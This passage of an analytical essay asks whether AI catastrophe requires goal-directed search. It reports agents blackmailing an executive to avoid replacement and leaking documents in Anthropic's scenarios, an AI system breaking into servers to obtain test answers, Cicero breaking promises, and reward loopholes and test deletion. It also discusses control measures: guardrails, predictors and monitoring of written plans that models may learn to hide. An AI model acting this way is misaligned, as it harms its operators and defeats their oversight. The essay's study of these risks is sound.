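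These results date from spring 2025 and are a poor basis for reassurance. A model that stops measuring too early is already able to continue, and companies that sell agents have an obvious reason to train it to do so. Everitt and colleagues describe excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for an AI system using unsafe means to reach a distant goal.

### Goals that drift and errors that vary

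Agents can also drift from their goal during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving agents a goal in a simulated trading company and then pressuring them towards a competing one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. As the text got longer, the models became more likely to continue patterns from earlier in it. Botvinick and Plaut's network made a similar slip when it added cream to tea, because a familiar sequence replaced the right one. In their maze experiments, Arghal and colleagues found that changing the layout had little effect on the agent if the difficulty stayed the same, but that harder mazes did affect it.

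Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal at all. They split each model's error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which differs from run to run. Roughly,

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose an office needs 100 boxes of paper and an agent places the orders. If it orders 140 every time, its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. If it orders 60 half the time and 140 the other half, the average is right, the error is all variance, and its incoherence is 1. In both cases, every order is off by 40 boxes.

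Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. This held for every task and every leading model they measured. Whether larger models were more or less coherent depended on the experiment. The increase in incoherence over longer runs is evidence against the idea that agents fail by consistently carrying out a long scheme, and it suggests that many failures on long tasks will look more like accidents.

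But incoherence is measured as a share of the error, so it can rise while a model makes fewer mistakes overall. The measure also compares separate runs, so an agent that competently pursued a different wrong goal each time would score as highly incoherent, even though any single run could still harm people.

### Harmful steps to keep a goal

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested whether agents would harm their own employers to protect a goal. It placed 16 models from several companies in fictional offices. In the main scenario, the agent had a harmless business goal and access to the company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the agent that afternoon with a system that had a different goal, and that the same executive was having an affair.

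In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail a company executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In another, every model leaked confidential documents to a competitor in at least some runs. When the researchers removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone, and leaks became very rare. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not stop it. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but went ahead because it seemed the best way to reach their goal.

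Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived, and Anthropic largely agreed. The emails presented the threat and the means of blackmail together, and the setup left the agent few other ways to keep its goal. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models may also have been continuing a familiar kind of story, as Archer and Suhendra would expect.

One result counts against the idea that the models were only playing along. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that it was being tested. The result isn't conclusive, because a model that has just written "this is real" may be more inclined to continue the story as a thriller. Whatever the cause, a model that behaves better when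 it suspects a test is hard to evaluate.

The blackmail rates are some evidence of which means an agent might use, but little evidence of its horizon, since the executive was going to act within hours and one email was enough to threaten him. They also come from mid-2025 models and can't be used to estimate what later models would do. The comparison with the control runs is more useful for the four-premise argument. The same models with the same tools didn't blackmail the executive when doing so would have protected nothing, so the behaviour depended on what it would achieve, and none of the scenarios gave the agent a separate planner.

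## Does going beyond human examples require search towards a goal?

The best agents of 2026 can finish work that would take a professional a week, but most of it is of a kind that people have done many times before. A defender of the four-premise argument could concede that ordinary competence may not need search towards a goal, but maintain that invention does, and that an AI could not outwit humanity without inventing things nobody had taught it. On this view, a system that only reuses what people have written might do a lot of damage but could not take over.

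Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, makes the best case that invention requires search. In early 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that he thought language models could not wipe out humans and run the world by themselves. He still put the chance of AI ending in disaster at 90 per cent, mainly because he expects a different kind of AI to replace language models.

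### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, considers an AI that could found and run innovative companies for years, or invent new scientific paradigms, without human help. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) His argument goes as follows:

- Such feats need an explanation, because an AI that chose its actions at random would almost never achieve them.
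- Only two explanations work in practice. In the first, which Byrnes calls consequentialism, the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. In the second, imitative learning, the AI predicts what a skilled human would do and does the same.
- Imitation can't take an AI far beyond its human examples.
- A superintelligence has to go far beyond them, so it will draw its abilities from consequentialism.
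- Consequentialism is ruthless by default. The AI will lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its goal, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies.

Byrnes thinks the danger is the same whatever happens to language models. He expects them to go on relying on imitation, so that some other design reaches superintelligence first. If somebody does get language models to superintelligence, he thinks it will be by making them consequentialist.

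The other design Byrnes has in mind is "brain-like" AI, which would use the same learning methods as the human brain. One part would choose what to do, another would estimate how much reward will follow, and the system would plan with a world model. He thinks that, for safety purposes, it would be more like MuZero than like a language model.

In an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains why such an agent wouldn't pick up human decency by watching people. Suppose someone with no social instincts sees Ahmed stand in a queue and get an ice cream. She learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but this gives her no reason to queue unless she already likes ice cream. A language model in training, by contrast, learns to write whatever people wrote next, without having to want anything. It therefore picks up people's habits, including their kindness, along with their skills.

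The brain-like agent gets its desires from a reward function that programmers write in code, and agents are good at finding loopholes in code. PlayFun, a game-playing program, paused Tetris indefinitely so that it would never lose. Byrnes expects a capable planner to exploit loopholes in more innocent-sounding rewards too. An agent rewarded when a person is happy may consider forcibly drugging that person. An agent penalized for lying may learn only to avoid getting caught.

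Humans are the obvious counterexample, since Byrnes believes their brains also run on reward and planning, yet most people aren't ruthless. He attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system, and he studies how they work in the hope that programmers can copy them. His last premise therefore applies only if nobody solves this problem, and it doesn't imply that search is ruthless by nature. Even ruthless search can be harmless when its goal is narrow enough, and Byrnes is happy for such systems to play chess or design chips.

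### The sealed box

When readers pressed Byrnes on why imitation should not go far beyond its examples, he told them to imagine millions of language models sealed in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in 30,000 BC had much the same brains as people today, and they went on to invent science and industry with nobody to teach them. Byrnes asked whether the models would have done anything similar by the time we opened the box.

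Byrnes thinks this is impossible for language models as we know them. They could store their discoveries as text and reread it, but he says they handle large amounts of interconnected material poorly when it is unlike anything in their weights. They could instead update their weights, but errors will build up if they keep every new idea that seems right. They need some test of whether an idea works, and Byrnes argues that any such test amounts to an objective. Over the centuries, more and more of the models' knowledge would come from pursuing that objective, and the influence of human text would fade.

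Byrnes is probably right that the box needs a test, but the test could be narrower than he suggests. Scientists who keep the theories that best predict experiments are selecting for accuracy, and they can do this without wanting the world to turn out in any particular way. However, a civilisation also has to choose between plans, and the natural test of a plan is whether it gets results. One reader suggested continuing to train the models' character throughout, so that its influence never fades, and pointed out that people interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have. Nobody has tried such continued training over anything like the period Byrnes describes.

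Another reader objected that humans did invent all these things, so a perfect imitation of humans would invent them too. Byrnes replied with an example in which Joe spends a month learning category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe before or after that month, but not the learning in between. In his view, a model trained on the diaries of a thousand such students would learn category theory and the usual misconceptions about it, but not how to make sense of a field that nobody has invented yet. The reader answered that this is a failure to imitate people well and does not show that imitation itself is limited. That seems correct, so only experiments can show how far imitation goes.

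The reader also wondered whether people who forgot everything after an hour could still invent a lot by taking obsessive notes, as agents do with their notes files. Byrnes thought they couldn't. He imagined people from a century before linear algebra trying to invent it in one-hour shifts, each leaving notes for the next. The subject consists of many linked concepts, and no newcomer could absorb them well enough in an hour to add another. Whether models have the same problem depends on how much they can absorb from text in a single run.

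### Search during training and search in action

Another objection was that impressive feats might have a third explanation. One reader replied that nobody has found another method that works, and that even evolution is a very slow kind of consequentialist learning because it keeps whatever reproduces.

Counting evolution makes the category of consequentialism very broad, because an evolved bacterium needn't search for anything itself. A network trained by reward needn't search either, since it may act on stored responses. Byrnes counts both reward-trained agents and planning programs as consequentialist, and loosely defines consequentialism as "what amounts to" having desires and running "some search process". If search during training is enough, a superintelligence could get its abilities from consequentialism without searching when it acts.

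Even if Byrnes means that the system itself must search as it acts, his argument doesn't require a separate part that does the searching. The Sokoban agent learned from reward alone, and its planning is spread over most of its network. Finding no planning module in a system therefore wouldn't show that it was only imitating people. Byrnes's argument gives some support to premise 2 for extreme feats, but none to premise 3.

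### How much does reward training add?

Current language models get both kinds of training. Pretraining on human text is imitation. Developers then use reinforcement learning to strengthen answers that people or other models rate highly, or that pass an automatic check, such as correct solutions to math problems.

Byrnes nevertheless attributes about 99 per cent of these models' competence to imitation. To explain why, he gives some "somewhat-made-up" figures for the chance that a model answers a request for a difficult proof correctly:

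| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 10^50 |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on ratings | 1% |
| After training on checkable problems | 30% |

If each bit doubles the chance of success, pretraining supplies about 156 bits and the two later stages about eight between them, so imitation accounts for 95 per cent of the total. But many of the 156 bits come from learning to write sentences and equations at all, while the last eight raise the model's success rate from near zero to almost a third. A small number of bits could also change what a model aims at. Byrnes himself suspects that training on checkable problems makes models more inclined to lie and cheat, partly because heavy users have reported this.

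He also cites studies from 2025 which suggest that reward training mostly makes a model more likely to use abilities it already has. Yue and colleagues compared reward-trained models with the pretrained models they came from. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with enough attempts the pretrained models solved at least as many problems. Karan and Du achieved gains similar to those of reward training just by changing how they sampled text from a pretrained model.

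Byrnes uses invented figures to show how this could happen. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof on each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of finding it at least once in a thousand attempts. For an unsolved problem, though, the initial chance might be one in a trillion. Raising it to one in a thousand would turn a proof that nobody will ever see into one that appears within a day. The studies also date from a time when developers used less reward training, and Byrnes accepts that his estimate may stop being true if they use much more.

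### The proofs of autumn 2026

Byrnes told Shapira that language models struggle more the further they get into territory no human has explored. A few months later, AI systems began solving famous open problems in mathematics.

The first of the autumn's results concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2026) under the same title, the company set agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, and they found this proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating it into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, took another 17 hours.

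The proof is correct, but it is hard to say how much of it was new to the model. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year and had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI did not answer that question, but told him that the model did not look up user data.

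On 6 October, OpenAI released 706 more results. It said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. For those results, no outside program generated thousands of candidates and picked the best. The agent may well have tried and rejected many approaches, but it would have done so in its own reasoning.

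Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the model proved it in every dimension. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the key step was a new auxiliary equation.

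The same announcement included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. Most experts believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers had assumed it. This is good evidence against the simple view that models just repeat what experts would say, because such a model would have described the hypothesis as true.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. In November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct, having confirmed that the code proved the right statement and run it through several independent checking programs.

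Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had been combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right counterpart in the full problem. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. An older proof of a related result relies on multiplicity, which is roughly how many times over a function is zero at a point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Using ideas from the simplified setting, Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested its length. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

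### What the proofs show about novelty

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. It adds that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to know yet how useful its ideas will be elsewhere. By Tao's standard, though, the proof goes beyond human examples, as do several of OpenAI's proofs.

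Byrnes could reply that these are single steps beyond what people already knew, while the models in the sealed box would have to take thousands, each building on the last. People chose most of the problems, and Alpöge steered Claude through an important part of the work. But Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI had released on 6 October and ends less than six weeks later with a proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis. If his proof drew on that result, AI systems have already begun to build on each other's discoveries, although a human made the connection.

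He could also reply that these models are no longer mainly imitators. OpenAI's October announcement doesn't describe how it trained its model, but mathematics is well suited to reward training because a computer can check the answers. If the model needed reward training to succeed, his claim about the limits of imitation still holds, but his estimate that imitation supplies 99 per cent of models' competence is wrong. If imitation was enough, his claim about its limits is doubtful. Without details of the training, nobody outside the companies can tell which is true.

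### What they leave open about goals

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* tells a story about an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to help. The real proof did not involve anything like this, but it is only weak evidence about whether Bostrom's story could happen, because his AI was far more powerful than Claude and had no goal except the proof.

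A milder kind of ruthlessness would be to cheat the proof checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes writing one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in such checkers, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. This is modest evidence against the idea that agents trained to succeed will take any shortcut they can find, but OpenAI's system did take one when it broke into Hugging Face's servers to get the solutions to its test.

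Searching for a proof also differs from searching for ways to change the world. The steps of a proof are statements, so a system can search through them with a single goal without hurting anyone. A system that searched just as well for ways to win contracts or avoid shutdown could do harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything people can definitely test, including AI research. Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

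Novelty is also a questionable threshold for catastrophe. Shapira pointed out to Byrnes that an AI might destroy the world uncreatively, for instance by programming weapons with methods already on the internet. Byrnes agreed that this was a separate issue and encouraged others to work on it. Defenders against an AI that copied known methods could still come up with new ones, if they had enough time.

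## What the answer means for designing safe systems

An AI system built without a planner can still learn to plan, as the Sokoban agent did. This is a weakness of trying to make a system safe by leaving out the planner, as anyone who accepts the four-premise argument might do. The best-known proposal for a powerful AI that isn't an agent therefore leaves out goals instead.

### Predictors without goals

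Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build an AI that predicts the world accurately without trying to change it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this design Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next.

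The case for Scientist AI rests on the claim that an AI can be dangerous in the way people fear only if it has intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence, very few ways to act, and no goals. The argument still holds if the system can plan. To predict what a skilled hacker will do next, for example, it may have to work out a good plan from the hacker's position. The design therefore relies on premise 1, that the danger comes from pursuing goals, and not on premises 3 or 4.

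Scientist AI's training differs from a language model's in two main ways. First, the data separate what people claim from what is true. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's claim that its product is safe counts as evidence that the company said so, and the system has to judge separately whether the claim is true. Second, training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. A forecaster rewarded for long-term accuracy might learn to make the world more predictable, but one that only has to explain a fixed set of past data gains nothing by doing so.

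Training could still produce a system with a hidden goal by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formula for how likely this is:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group when untrained networks with random weights are grouped by how well they fit the data. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. With invented numbers, if *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the risk is at most one in a million.

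Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that fit together. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards such answers. But they assume a limit on *C* and don't prove that *C* is small, so the formula is reassuring only if that assumption holds. They suggest testing the assumption by checking whether the information that guides training could identify dangerous networks.

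A toy example in the same paper shows what a ban on favouring outcomes can achieve. A number starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the odds of each move. A forecaster with a secret goal of reaching 5 would push the number up when it is below 5 and down when it is above. If the forecaster must treat mirror-image outcomes alike, any pull towards 5 has to come with an equal pull towards −5, so it can't steer to either. It could still steer towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

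### How a predictor becomes an agent

A LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected that the line between predictors and agents depends on how people use the output. An AI that rates chess moves is a predictor, but it becomes a chess player as soon as somebody plays the moves it rates highest. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network learned only to predict Stockfish's estimates, and it became a strong player in this way.

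Users could do the same with Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues describe how someone might repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out each answer, and add the results to the next question. Today's language-model agents run on this same loop. Raymond D, another forum commenter, thinks the loop could arise by accident whenever the system's answers regularly affect the world. Even a single answer might be enough. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* points out that a good answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to cure it.

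Bengio now plans to build such an agent. In April 2026, he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that an honest predictor can be turned into a policy by asking which actions would achieve the user's goal safely. He expects to extend the mathematical guarantees to agents of this kind. The published guarantees don't cover them, as LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) makes clear. (LawZero is the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the design.)

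The predictor could still be useful as a guardrail, which checks the proposed actions of another AI. In its simplest form, the guardrail compares the chance of harm with and without the action:

increase in risk = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)]

where *p* is the predicted chance of harm if the action goes ahead and *q* the chance if it doesn't. Suppose an agent wants to install a software patch that would raise the chance of a serious failure from 1 to 2 per cent. The increase is about 0.70, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would block the patch.

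Such a guardrail depends on the accuracy of its predictions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven language models in two environments and found that relying more heavily on predicted consequences did not steadily improve safety. It sometimes made agents complete fewer tasks, and it used much more computation. The predictions were considerably worse over longer horizons. A predictor trained in Bengio's way might do better, but harm that builds up over many steps, as premise 1 describes, seems to be the hardest kind to predict.

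Separating prediction from action still has advantages. A system trained for years to raise a company's share price would almost certainly become an agent, while one trained to explain a fixed set of data might not. If it didn't, people could decide whether to add a loop that turns its predictions into actions, and could inspect the loop's code if they added one.

### Planners that people can see

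Another approach is to give the system a planner that people can read, as Meta did with Cicero. The seven players in Diplomacy negotiate in private and then all move at once, so Cicero has to predict what the others will do. Let τ(*a*) be the probability that a human player would choose the set of moves *a*, and *Q*(*a*) how well Cicero expects those moves to turn out. In simplified form, its planner chooses *a* with a probability proportional to

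τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

A higher λ keeps Cicero closer to human play. Suppose people choose a cautious option 80 per cent of the time and a bold one 20 per cent of the time, and the options are worth 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. The planner chooses the bold option 23 per cent of the time with λ at 1 and 65 per cent of the time with λ at 0.1. In 40 online games in 2022, Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than once.

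A planner like this is easier to constrain than one spread across a network's weights. Its developers can record every option it considers, forbid some of them, or change λ, which is why Cicero reassured Newport. As Hubinger and colleagues noted, hand-coding a planner also weakens the pressure on training to produce one. But constraining the hand-coded planner is enough only if the system has no other, so the approach depends on premise 4 being true of the system's learned parts.

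Cicero also shows that a planner people can read may still produce behaviour they didn't want. Its developers had tried to make it honest, yet Peter Park and colleagues later described a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack the North Sea and then promised to defend England. The planner linked messages only to the current turn's moves and did not model how a broken promise would affect trust later. This deception doesn't require a hidden planner, since the visible one included no value for keeping promises.

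### LeCun's fixed objectives

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a more general design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A learned world model predicts the outcome of each possible series of actions, and the system searches for the series with the lowest total cost. In lecture slides, LeCun (2023) calls this cost "energy" and describes reasoning and planning as minimising it. The basic costs sit in a separate module that neither training nor the AI can change. A second module, the critic, learns to predict future costs. LeCun has also proposed adding guardrails, which are fixed costs for unsafe behaviour.

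The delivery robot could add up penalty points for each route and take the route with the lowest total. Suppose each move adds 1 point and passing within a metre of a worker adds 1,000. If a worker is standing on the top route, its four moves total 1,004 points, while the six moves around the bottom total 6. The robot goes around the bottom, and anyone can check the reason by comparing the two totals.

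A cost for kindness is much harder to write down. The original paper suggests costs for hunger, pain and lack of novelty, along with social drives such as pleasure at seeing people happy. Byrnes replied in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the costs for hunger, pain and lack of novelty would push an AI to escape human control. For instance, an AI that must avoid running out of battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. Removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because almost any ambitious goal, such as designing a better solar cell, gives an AI similar reasons to seek power.

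Byrnes also tried to work out how engineers might build the social drives. People could rate video clips for whether the humans in them are happy, in pain, or praising the AI. Engineers could train a network to imitate the ratings, then freeze it and put it in the cost module. But an AI could then get excellent scores by drugging people, the same kind of loophole that Byrnes expects in reward functions. It might also discover that videos with certain strange textures fool the frozen network into giving very high scores.

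The critic could make similar mistakes about plans unlike any it has seen. A good planner makes both problems worse because it searches many unusual plans for the one with the lowest predicted cost, and it may well choose a plan that the system has badly misjudged.

One response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests relying more on scientific theories and less on intuitive guesses, but doesn't call this a solution. (H-JEPA is the type of world model in LeCun's design.) Byrnes's objection seems right. A visible planner still has its advantages, but a fixed objective is safe only if it is the right one.

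Bengio and colleagues face a version of this problem too. They admit that a definition of harm able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their definition can be imperfect as long as nothing is searching for ways around it, as an agent would be if it kept proposing plans until one got past the guardrail.

### Changing the target of a learned search

If training has already produced a planner, researchers might be able to redirect it. John Wentworth proposed in 2022 that they find the general search process inside a trained network and change what it searches for. They could, for example, replace its target with the network's concept of what the user wants. Researchers would still have to choose a good target, but would no longer have to worry that training had produced a different one.

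For this to work, the network must make its important decisions through a general search, with a target that researchers can find and overwrite. It must also have a concept suitable for use as the new target. The proposal therefore depends on premise 4 being false and something close to premise 3 being true. Researchers would have nothing to redirect if training has produced no search, and there may be no single target to change if the planning is mixed in with the network's other computations.

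A critic objected that the main work of planning is coming up with options. A network can't compare 10^100 plans, so it might consider ten, or a million, and the quality of its choice depends mainly on how it found them. If a company's purchasing agent has learned to look only at the cheapest suppliers, changing its target from low prices to high quality won't change where it looks, so it will pick the best of those suppliers' bad products.

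Wentworth replied that a system can generate useful shortcuts for any target, for example by ignoring some of the constraints. If the delivery robot ignores shelves and barriers, it can estimate a distance by counting rows and columns. By this count, the original desk is three moves from the cell above the robot's starting point, and the moved desk is five. The same rule gives both estimates, so nobody has to teach the robot a new shortcut when the desk moves. Wentworth also expected a general search to call itself to solve smaller problems, in which case researchers would change only the main target and leave the smaller searches alone.

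The critic accepted that this was a plausible design but still expected real systems to depend more on habits specific to their training. They also disagreed about how much people rely on habits. Wentworth mentioned a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas, which suggests that people can apply a general ability to almost any task. But he conceded that most people spend most of their time acting on stored habits.

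The experiments on trained networks mostly support the critic. MuZero's learned estimates did not suit a different search, and editing the maze-solving network's cheese channels redirected it only partly. A messy system like the maze-solver might follow a new target in familiar tests but revert to its old behaviour elsewhere. Partial knowledge of a network could still be useful for monitoring. For example, if a model represents dangerous viruses while answering a question about cooking, that is worth investigating even if nobody can find the model's goal.

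### Reading the plan

For now, the plans that agents write down are the easiest to inspect. A person or another AI can read an agent's reasoning and notes and stop the agent before it acts. If the agent repairing the online shop wrote that it would pass the refund tests by deleting them, a monitor could step in before it did.

This approach doesn't rely on premises 3 or 4, since it makes no difference which part of the system produced the plan. It does rely on a loose version of premise 2, that long tasks require some kind of planning. It also relies on an assumption outside the four premises, that the important parts of the plan must pass through text people can understand.

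Long tasks still depend heavily on such text. An agent's notes to itself are better evidence than an explanation written for a supervisor, because the agent needs them for its later steps. But the notes can be misleading, and models can do more and more reasoning without writing it down. Developers could make matters worse by penalising models for writing about bad plans, which may teach them to hide the plans instead of dropping them. They could also replace written notes with a form of memory that people can't read.

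Reading the plan is most useful against harm that takes many steps, such as a long attempt to gain access to a company's servers. It offers much less protection against an agent that can do serious damage with one command, because it may be able to choose that command without writing down a plan.
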